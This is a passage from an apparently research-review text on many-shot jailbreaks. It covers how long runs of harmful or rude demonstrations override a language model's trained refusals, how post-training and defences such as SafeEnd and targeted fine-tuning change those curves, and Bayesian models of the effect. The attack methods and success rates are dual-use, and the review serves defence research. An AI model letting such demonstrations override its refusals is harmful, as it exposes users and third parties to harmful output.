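| Harmful answers, third set | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 demonstrations) |

Without demonstrations, the model almost never insulted anyone, and it refused harmful requests about as reliably. Four rude exchanges made two in five replies insulting, while four harmful ones changed little. So how reliably a model behaves without demonstrations is a poor guide to how many will override that behaviour. The difference may arise because a rude reply can still answer the question, so the model has to change only its manner, whereas a harmful reply also goes against a trained refusal.

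### Ordinary tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues tested the hypothesis that overrides work like ordinary in-context learning by measuring learning curves on six sets of harmless questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense. These curves followed power laws, as the override curves did. The researchers also analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads and found that both produced similar power laws, but they did not check whether real models use either.

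The match supports the premise only weakly, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. For instance, the Bayesian scaling laws mentioned earlier fit similar data without referring to attention heads. It would be better evidence if changes to the model strengthened or weakened both kinds of learning together.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from demonstrations on many tasks. Their exponents for the undesired behaviours were also larger, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of those behaviours. Larger models were also easier to override in the flipped-label tests.

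Fouilhé and colleagues found the opposite for false claims about capital cities, where larger models kept to the memorised answer more often. Both results could be right if a larger model starts further from the demonstrated behaviour but moves towards it faster. The starting point would then matter most when a prompt contains one or two false statements, while the speed would matter more when it contains hundreds of demonstrations.

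### What post-training changes

Most developers rely on post-training to prevent undesired behaviour, so Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several points during supervised and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, which made insults and deception less likely without demonstrations, but neither lowered the exponent. In the invented example, post-training moved the model from the first column of the table to the second and never towards the third.

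Anil and colleagues then trained directly on prompts that contained up to ten demonstrations of bad behaviour and were followed by a good response, and tested with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same, with both supervised and reinforcement learning. The floor $K$ had not moved noticeably during ordinary post-training either. They conclude that a lasting solution would need to lower the exponent or raise the floor.

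When the prompt in this experiment demonstrated good behaviour instead, the slope went to zero as training continued, because the model already behaved that way and further examples added no new information. Training can therefore flatten the curve for one behaviour while leaving it steep for another. The exponent depends on both the model and the task, so a single number for how fast a model learns from its context would be misleading.

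If these results held generally, they would fit the burstiness hypothesis. Post-training would determine how likely a model is to be rude without demonstrations, and something else, perhaps pretraining, would determine how quickly demonstrations raise that likelihood. Later work suggests that these two influences are less separate.

### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery lowered the slope by combining two measures. The first, input sanitisation, removes the special markers that separate user and assistant turns from any text the user supplies, so that a pasted dialogue looks less like a real one. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and long runs of bad behaviour followed by an appropriate reply.

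Fine-tuning alone raised the share of appropriate replies after 48 rude exchanges from 3–4% to at least 97%. The slope flattened or reversed on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth it was shallower but still downward. Extrapolating from that slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would take roughly 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, to begin overriding the trained behaviour. That is four times the 8,192-token limit they worked within, but it would fit within the limit of about 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1 models.

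They attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data, which included dialogues marked in unfamiliar ways. They report that without such examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The experiments also differ in scale. The model has only 8 billion parameters, and the 8,192-token limit kept the tests to 48 demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues tested hundreds of demonstrations on larger models. The curve looks flat up to 48 demonstrations but could fall later, although no such bend appeared in the earlier study.

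The fine-tuned model could still learn from its context. In one task, it had to infer only from demonstrations that it should turn a row of ones and zeros into "odds" and "evens", and it did this as well as before fine-tuning. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was its style. The judges compared pairs of replies from ordinary conversations and preferred the original model's 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied training set would remove most of this difference.

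These results bear on the third premise. If following bad examples and learning a new task were one ability, weakening the first should have damaged the second, and on this task it did not. The same researchers also tried to block overrides by adjusting the model's internal activations, but those adjustments either had no effect or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. The two abilities may share many of the same mechanisms, and fine-tuning may teach the model when not to use them.

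### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Another defence, SafeEnd, leaves the model's weights unchanged and appends one fixed example of a refused request to every prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. (The first author is Kejia Chen; a different Chen led the 2024 work on parallel structures.) With 32 harmful demonstrations, SafeEnd reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2% on one standard set of harmful requests. The rate stayed at or below about 4% on all four models in that test as the number of demonstrations grew from 32 to 256.

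The defence depends heavily on the position of the added example. The same refusal lowered the rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, and to 42.5% when placed in the middle. Anil and colleagues had found something similar on Claude 2.0 with 205 demonstrations. Refusals at the start cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning both before and after the prompt cut it to 2%.

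SafeEnd's side effects were small. Llama-3.1's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed on three of four measures and doubled on the fourth, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The defence protects a model only when the provider controls the final prompt, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

SafeEnd's effect on the curve is also unclear, because Kejia Chen and colleagues count successes and do not measure NLL, and a count can stay near zero while the NLL is still falling. Some of their baseline figures conflict. The undefended Qwen2.5 model has a success rate of 39.5% with 32 demonstrations in the main comparison, but in the test of longer prompts it has 22.0% with 32 and reaches 39.5% only with 256.

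One explanation of the method treats demonstrations as a temporary form of fine-tuning. As harmful demonstrations increased from one to 16, the model's internal representation of the same harmful question moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts towards that of harmless ones. According to this explanation, adding a refusal after the question moves the representation back. That can't be quite right for a standard language model, because text after a question cannot change how the model represents the question, though it can change the reply that follows.

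### Demonstrations or length?

Every added demonstration also lengthens the prompt, so part of an override curve might reflect length rather than learning. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a long context could weaken refusals even when it contained no harmful demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations alone does not predict this, because such a context contains no example of the behaviour to learn. However, the prompts also included an instruction that worked against the model's safety training, so length was not the only factor.

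Length can also have the opposite effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models that carry out tasks in several steps, and padded their prompts to various lengths. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and in some models they rose significantly. Task performance had fallen sharply by the time prompts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of over a million. A long prompt may therefore disturb a model's behaviour in general, raising or lowering refusals depending on the model.

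To tell whether a model is responding to the length of the prompt or learning from its content, an experiment has to keep the number of exchanges fixed and vary what they show. Dai and Patel (2026) did this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, testing four open models with between four and 128 exchanges. Some exchanges showed the assistant complying with a harmful request, and the rest showed it answering an ordinary one. They then asked the model a new harmful question. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance rose clearly with the share of harmful exchanges, which length alone would not explain. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, resisted almost every mixture.

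Dai and Patel next kept the number of harmful exchanges, $N_h$, fixed and added $N_b$ harmless ones. They summarised the results with the formula

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1),$$

where $P$ is the probability of compliance and $P/(1-P)$ is the odds. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless exchanges protect the model, even though they lengthen the prompt.

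| Model | $\beta_2$ | Effect of adding 30 harmless exchanges on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Fall by about half |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Fall by 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Rise by 12% |

The last column is calculated from the formula using natural logarithms. The Gemma and Llama results are the opposite of what we would expect if only prompt length mattered. They fit the view that all the demonstrations jointly influence the model, since helpful answers to ordinary questions are examples of its trained behaviour. The OLMo result fits a simpler rule in which only the harmful examples matter. Length may still contribute in much longer prompts, which this experiment did not test.

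The effect of the harmless exchanges also depended on the stage of training. An earlier version of OLMo, which had received only supervised post-training, became more compliant with harmful requests after seeing more harmless ones ($\beta_2 = +0.092$). The effect disappeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and did not return after reinforcement learning. The earlier version apparently generalised from the helpful answers to helping with any request. Only one model family could be tested this way, because most developers don't release versions from partway through training.

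### Copying the wording without the behaviour

Dai and Patel also tested whether models copy a repeated word more readily than a repeated behaviour. They began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral word and checked whether the model's reply began with it too.

Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals with the opening word from the demonstrations, so it had copied their wording but not their compliance. Gemma-4-31B almost never used that opening when it refused, but often did when it complied. Across all the harmful questions, Llama adopted the wording much more often than it complied, while Gemma complied more often than it adopted the wording.

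An induction head could explain the copied word in Llama's refusals, but it could not by itself explain a change from refusing to complying. Llama often copied the word while still refusing. A burstier corpus might strengthen this kind of copying without changing how many demonstrations are needed to override a refusal.

### More recent models

Many demonstrations could still override trained behaviour in 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on testing released with the model that May, Anthropic reported that the model acted on harmful requests about 25% of the time in one many-shot test drawn from the original study. The rate was almost the same for two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. Anthropic noted that its protections against the most serious harms include some that are separate from the model's own behaviour.

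Other recent figures are lower. In tests by Kejia Chen and colleagues, 32 harmful demonstrations succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence added. Even 256 succeeded only 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. The comparison with Llama's 63.5% isn't entirely fair, because companies may place filters around models offered online. GPT-OSS-20B is a better example of resistance because Dai and Patel tested it as an open-weight model. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained it specifically against long runs of harmful demonstrations.

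None of these results gives an intercept or an exponent, so they cannot show whether newer models start further from the undesired behaviour or learn it more slowly. The models also differ in size, pretraining text and post-training, so even if the most resistant model was trained on the least bursty corpus, it would be impossible to tell which difference made it resistant.

### Training data and reliance on conflicting context

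No study appears to relate the pretraining statistics of language models to curves like these. Azizian and Hasan's theoretical bound for rare tasks comes close, but their models have no trained behaviour for the context to override.

The closest experiment is in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, which tests whether informative contexts in training make a model more dependent on context later. The paper fine-tunes Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question comes with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them are about the right field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when they supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

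Training only the attention layers made models more vulnerable to misleading documents, while training only the feed-forward layers preserved more of their existing knowledge. The handwriting experiments showed the same opposition between copying and memorising, but these results come from language models of ordinary size.

The study also trained very small models from scratch on four kinds of simple rule, varying the number of demonstrations per training example. At test time, some prompts demonstrated a consistent but wrong rule, such as leaving a digit unchanged when the task was to flip it. Models trained with more demonstrations were more easily misled on two kinds of rule, operations on binary digits and operations on strings of text. Their accuracy fell towards chance but not to zero, so the wrong examples disrupted the trained rule more than they replaced it. The same was true of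 GPT-3 with flipped labels. The number of demonstrations made no difference for arithmetic on final digits, and it mattered only at the longest length for a letter-shifting cipher.

Bursty text also makes the context more informative, so these results are consistent with the burstiness hypothesis, but they don't test it directly. The experiments varied how relevant the documents were or how many demonstrations each training example held, not how strongly words cluster in a natural corpus. The fine-tuning came after pretraining, when a developer could also train the model in the opposite direction. The study reports accuracy with supporting and conflicting contexts, but not how the probability of a wrong answer changes with the number of demonstrations, so it is unclear whether training changed the intercept or the exponent.

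## Models of how demonstrations outweigh a trained prior

Several researchers treat an override as a change of belief. For example, a model trained to be polite initially assigns a high probability to polite answers, and each rude answer in the prompt counts as evidence that lowers that probability. A formula for this update shows what determines how many demonstrations are needed and where the burstiness of training text could matter.

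### Two hypotheses about the speaker

Suppose the model considers only two possibilities, that the assistant in this conversation is courteous or that it is rude. The prior odds are the odds of rude to courteous before any demonstrations. By Bayes' theorem, each demonstration multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio $r$, which is the probability of that answer from a rude assistant divided by its probability from a courteous one. If the ratio is always the same, then after $n$ demonstrations

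$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + n\log r .$$

The two hypotheses become equally likely when the second term cancels the first, at

$$n^* = \frac{\log(1/\text{prior odds})}{\log r}.$$

With a ratio of 2, each demonstration doubles the odds. Reaching even odds then takes about 20 demonstrations from prior odds of one in a million, because $2^{20}$ is about a million, and about 30 from prior odds of one in a billion. Training that makes rudeness a thousand times less likely therefore raises the number needed by only about ten. Weaker evidence raises it much more. With a ratio of 1.1, the same two priors require about 145 and 217 demonstrations.

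The model's behaviour can change suddenly even though the evidence builds up steadily. If the probability that the assistant is rude starts at one in a million, it rises to 0.1% after 10 demonstrations, 51% after 20 and 99% after 27.

But a ratio of 2 seems too low given how rarely trained language models are rude. If a courteous assistant is rude once in 10,000 answers and a rude one half the time, the ratio is 5,000, and two demonstrations would outweigh prior odds of one in a million. Real language models often need tens or hundreds of demonstrations. Each demonstration must therefore count as much weaker evidence than this simple model implies, so researchers who fit such models to data add a term that reduces its weight.

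### A scaling law from Bayes' theorem

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues derive a curve for the probability of the demonstrated answer:

$$P(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}} .$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour and $\rho_-$ that of the alternative. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each behaviour. The efficiency $K$ sets how much each demonstration counts, and $K = 1$ gives a full Bayesian update.

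After $n$ demonstrations, each hypothesis has a weight equal to its prior times the probability it gave to everything seen so far, or $\rho P^{Kn}$. The formula's prediction for the next answer is the average of $P_+$ and $P_-$ using those weights. Arora and colleagues keep the formula compact by assuming that all the demonstrations are identical, which is never true of real prompts.

Suppose $P_+$ is 0.9, $P_-$ is 0.001 and the prior odds are one in a million. With $K = 1$, two demonstrations bring the odds close to even. With $K = 0.035$, 58 demonstrations have the same effect. The 0.035 is the fitted efficiency of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests, and the other numbers are invented.

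They first tested the law on artificial text with five hidden concepts, like that of Xie and colleagues. They trained small transformers on this text and compared the law with three other curves: the ordinary power law, a "bounded" power law that also levels off when there are few demonstrations, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of $n$. The table gives the typical error of each as a fraction of the average value.

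| Curve | Artificial text, whole curve | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

All four fit complete curves about equally well. The Bayesian law was clearly better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but the power law had a slightly lower average error when both were given the first 10% or 20%.

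The fitted parameters were also sensible. The text used the five concepts equally often, and their estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal. Longer demonstrations, which carry more information, generally gave a higher $K$.

Arora and colleagues then imitated post-training by training the models further on one concept. A small amount of supervised training changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other concepts mostly intact. More supervised training changed that knowledge too, and larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected text changed the models' knowledge of every concept, including the preferred one, and all four curves fitted less well as this training continued.

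### Did instruction tuning change only the prior?

The comparison most relevant to override is between the base and post-trained (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues found that Instruct had lower priors for harmful answers and for the answers of three undesirable personas. With enough demonstrations, its posterior probability for these behaviours still rose to nearly 1. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not how readily the model learns the behaviours from context.

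Their fitted efficiencies are less tidy.

| Behaviour | $K$, base | $K$, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

Each demonstration counted for less than half as much in Instruct as in the base model on the three personas, but more than twice as much on harmful answers. The evidence from one demonstration is $K\log(P_+/P_-)$, so a change in the probabilities could offset a change in $K$. $P_+$ for the persona answers rose from about 0.6 in the base model to almost 1 in Instruct. The parameters therefore support a lower prior, but they do not show that everything else stayed the same.

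Another weakness of the measure of harmful answers is that its curve tracks only the probability of "Here is how", the phrase that began every demonstrated answer. Dai and Patel found that Llama can copy an opening while still refusing, so part of this curve could reflect copied wording rather than compliance.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow and colleagues (2025) weaken the evidence in another way, by making each demonstration count for less than the one before. In their belief-dynamics model,

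$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ is the log prior odds and $\gamma$ is the evidence from the first demonstration. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly later ones lose value, and $\alpha = 0$ gives back the two-hypothesis model. The demonstrated behaviour becomes the more likely one at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

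The prior matters much more when demonstrations have diminishing returns. Suppose the first demonstration doubles the odds of the behaviour and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Overcoming prior odds of one in a million then takes about 400 demonstrations, compared with 20 if every demonstration doubled the odds. Overcoming odds of one in a billion takes about 900 instead of 30. Making the behaviour a thousand times less likely therefore adds about 500 demonstrations rather than ten.

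To test the model, Bigelow and colleagues tried to change the prior directly with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a language model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a persona. If steering acts on the prior, it should add a constant to the log odds whatever the number of demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect was roughly constant. Steering towards a persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and steering away from it increased that number. Very strong steering broke the pattern and left the language model answering at chance.

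The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at $r = 0.97$. The correlation was also 0.97 for a Gemma model, and it was 0.91 for a Qwen model. Bigelow and colleagues tested the predictions on steering strengths left out of the fitting, but the fitting data included the same language model's responses to the same persona at other strengths. The result shows that steering and demonstrations combine in a simple way, but not that the crossover for a new behaviour can be predicted from its rarity alone.

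*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) used this approach to predict jailbreak success, including for attacks that use images. It fitted an S-shaped curve to results from some combinations of contextual factors and accurately predicted the results for others.

Bayes' theorem does not supply the diminishing returns, however. Bigelow and colleagues took them from the power laws that earlier studies had observed. If the NLL of the $n$th example falls as $An^{-\alpha}$, the total over $N$ examples grows as

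$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

and they scaled the evidence to grow in the same way. Their model therefore describes the slowdown without explaining it, and it says nothing about whether the training text determines $\gamma$ or $\alpha$.

### Where burstiness could enter

The Dirichlet compound multinomial, the model of clustered words described earlier, is one way to connect the training text to the curve. The following example illustrates how burstiness could matter, but it is not a finding about real models.

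Replace words with kinds of answer, and suppose that each training document has its own rate of rude answers. Across all documents, the average rate is $p$. The smaller the concentration $a$, the more the rudeness is bunched into a few documents. A model that has learned these statistics perfectly and then sees $n$ rude answers in a row gives the next rude answer a probability of

$$P(n) = \frac{ap+n}{a+n}.$$

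Setting this equal to one half gives $n = a(1-2p)$. For rare behaviour, even odds therefore come after about $a$ demonstrations. The NLL is

$$-\log P(n) = \log\left(1+\frac{a(1-p)}{ap+n}\right) \approx \frac{a}{n}$$

for small $p$ and large $n$. The curve ends as a power law with an exponent of 1 and a height of $a$. The table compares two concentrations when one answer in a thousand is rude overall.

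| Rude demonstrations | Probability, $a = 100$ | NLL, $a = 100$ | Probability, $a = 10$ | NLL, $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.52 | 9.2% | 2.39 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 2.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 0.01 |

Both models are equally polite without demonstrations, but the one trained on burstier behaviour needs a tenth as many to reach any later row.

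The average rate $p$ hardly matters once the demonstrations begin. With $a = 100$, reducing $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the NLL at zero demonstrations, from 6.9 to 13.8, but after ten demonstrations the two values are 2.39 and 2.40. The first rude answer shows that this is one of the rare documents that contain rudeness, so later predictions depend on what such documents are like. Church found the same pattern in second mentions of a word in newswire.

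The two-hypothesis model allows only two assistants, one courteous and one rude, each with a fixed rate of rudeness. The Dirichlet version is also Bayesian, but it allows every possible rate. After 100 rude answers in a row, an assistant that is rude 99% of the time is still plausible, so some doubt remains and shrinks slowly.

The link to training text rests on a general result. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a sequence model that is optimal for its pretraining tasks makes approximately the predictions that Bayes' theorem would give for that mix of tasks, even though it never explicitly applies the theorem. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), for example, models using Mamba, an architecture without attention, were trained on random Markov chains. They learned to predict by Laplacian smoothing, which adds a constant to each count and has the same form as the fraction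 above.

Applying the illustration to real overrides takes several more assumptions:

- The relevant $a$ describes how rude answers cluster, not words, and no one has measured it.
- A single $a$ covers all behaviours, although Ackerman and Panickssery found that insults took far fewer demonstrations than harmful answers.
- Post-training leaves $a$ alone. It could easily raise it, because an assistant's training conversations are polite almost without exception.
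- The order of the demonstrations makes no difference.

The last assumption is wrong for refusals. With $a = 10$, adding one refusal to 32 harmful demonstrations should lower the probability of compliance from 76% to 74%, wherever the refusal appears. In the SafeEnd experiments, a refusal at the end of the prompt stopped most attacks, while the same refusal at the start hardly helped.

### The same curve from attention

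Anil and colleagues reached similar curves without mentioning beliefs. Their appendix describes a simplified transformer that handles a many-shot prompt as follows:

1. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token.
2. One attention head in a middle layer attends equally to all those tokens and averages what it finds.
3. Later layers use this average, together with the final question, to produce the answer.

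Induction heads that continue a repeated sequence are a special case. With few demonstrations, the average depends heavily on which ones the prompt happens to contain. It typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Across many prompts, positive and negative differences cancel, and what remains is an effect of their squares, which shrinks as $1/n$. The average probability of the undesired answer is then

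$$P(n) \approx P_\infty + \frac{c}{n},$$

where $P_\infty$ is its limit and $c$ depends on how much the demonstrations vary and how sharply the later layers respond. For the probability to rise with more demonstrations, $c$ must be negative.

A second route to the same exponent involves the special token that marks the start of the text. The head always gives this token some attention, but its share shrinks as the prompt grows. If the start token gets $w$ times as much attention as each demonstration, the head's output is

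$$\frac{w\,s+n\,\bar v}{w+n},$$

where $s$ is what the head reads from the start token and $\bar v$ is the average it reads from the demonstrations. This is the Dirichlet formula with different letters. The start token plays the part of the prior and $w$ plays the part of $a$. A head that gave the start token 100 times as much attention as each demonstration would produce the same curve as a concentration of 100, although $w$ may have nothing to do with how often documents repeat a behaviour.

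Arora and colleagues object that these mechanisms predict ordinary power laws, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The objection applies to the averaging mechanism, whose approximation holds only for many demonstrations. It is weaker against the start-token mechanism, because that fraction equals $s$ with no demonstrations, so it also levels off at that end.

### How the exponents compare

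The Dirichlet curve and both attention mechanisms predict an exponent of 1, at least with many demonstrations, but measured exponents vary. In synthetic tasks, *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) found that error fell as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for regression in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees. These results measure error on new tasks rather than the NLL of an unwanted behaviour, but they suggest that an exponent of 1 is typical only of simple problems.

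An exponent below 1 would not by itself rule out the Dirichlet curve, because that curve approaches its final slope of 1 only after many demonstrations. With $a = 100$, a straight line on log-log axes would have a slope of 0.28 between 1 and 10 demonstrations, 0.54 between 10 and 100, and 0.86 between 100 and 1,000. Researchers who stopped at 100 demonstrations would report an exponent well below 1.

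This could also make models with different concentrations appear to have different exponents. Between 10 and 100 demonstrations, the slope is 0.54 when $a$ is 100 and 0.86 when it is 10. Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models, which the illustration could reproduce if larger models behaved as though $a$ were smaller. The exponent did not always depend on size, though. Their appendix fits all sizes of an older model family with a single exponent on a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems, but the single-exponent formula failed on questions about psychopathy.

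The effect of post-training is harder to reproduce in the Dirichlet model. In the original many-shot study, post-training raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged. Lowering $p$ would barely affect the curve after the first demonstration. Raising $a$ would lift the whole curve, but it would also flatten the slope over the measurable range. The height would change without the slope only in the tail, where the demonstrated behaviour already dominates.

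If burstiness works as in this illustration, it mainly affects the height of the curve, which post-training also changes. In the simplest version of the burstiness hypothesis, however, post-training sets the height and pretraining sets the slope. A test for an effect of corpus burstiness should therefore examine both height and slope, and compare models before post-training where possible.

### Does a good fit show that the mechanism is Bayesian?

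The differences between the curves on real models were mostly not statistically significant, so none is a clear winner, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. A stronger reason for caution is that the start-token mechanism matches the Dirichlet formula, so more data of the same kind could never distinguish them. Better tests check for behaviour that a Bayesian learner must show.

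Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models against one such requirement, the martingale property. For example, a model might estimate the probability of heads from 50 coin flips, generate more flips that are added to the prompt, and then estimate the probability again. The estimate may change after any one generated series, but its average over many series should equal the original estimate, because the generated flips add no new information. A Bayesian learner that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant always has this property.

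Most of the models passed with 25 invented flips, GPT-4 being the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 as the models saw more flips. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to the Bayesian account. The models it tested started with a bias towards heads. Those without instruction tuning largely ignored a sentence stating how biased the coin was, but the models did respond to example flips. To see how they updated, the researchers used 100 flips in which the probability of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general shape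 of the models' predictions, but the fit was much better when older flips counted for less. Each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by a discount factor, 0.88 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version.

A discount of 0.47 means that the latest flip carries 53% of the total weight. If demonstrations of behaviour were weighted similarly, it would be much less surprising that one refusal at the end of a prompt can outweigh 32 harmful answers. But demonstrations can't be discounted this steeply, because a model that relied on only the last two or three would gain nothing from the hundredth. Instruction tuning lowered the discount in a Gemma model but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in a Mistral model, which is another sign that post-training can change both a model's prior and how it weighs evidence.

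Discounting older evidence may be a sensible response to real text, even though it violates the assumption that order is irrelevant. In clustered text, a word is more likely to recur soon after its last use than long after it, so a model trained on such text should give recent evidence more weight. It would then fail a test designed for data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips. Burstiness might therefore affect an override through both the concentration $a$ and the weight given to recent demonstrations. Falck and colleagues' results count against Bayesian learning that ignores order, but leave open whether models approximate Bayesian learning about documents whose topics come and go.

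Other errors are harder to explain this way. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The ideal prediction was $(1+\text{heads})/(2+\text{flips})$, which is the Dirichlet formula with $a = 2$ and $p = 0.5$. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, as they would if $a$ were larger. Larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. No value of $a$ allows that, because the formula gives a prediction between $p$ and the share of heads so far. The overshoot looks more like a choice between a few extreme hypotheses, such as a coin that nearly always lands heads.

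For burstiness, whether a model's learning curve depends on how behaviour clusters in its training text matters more than whether the model is exactly Bayesian. Curves fitted to real language models cannot show this, because they estimate each model's prior and response to evidence from its answers, without varying the training text. Arora and colleagues came closer by using artificial text, for which they knew the true priors and could compare them with the fitted ones. However, they used the same five concepts throughout, and each document kept to one of them. A direct, small-scale test would train models on texts whose documents switch concept at different rates, then measure how many demonstrations each model needs.
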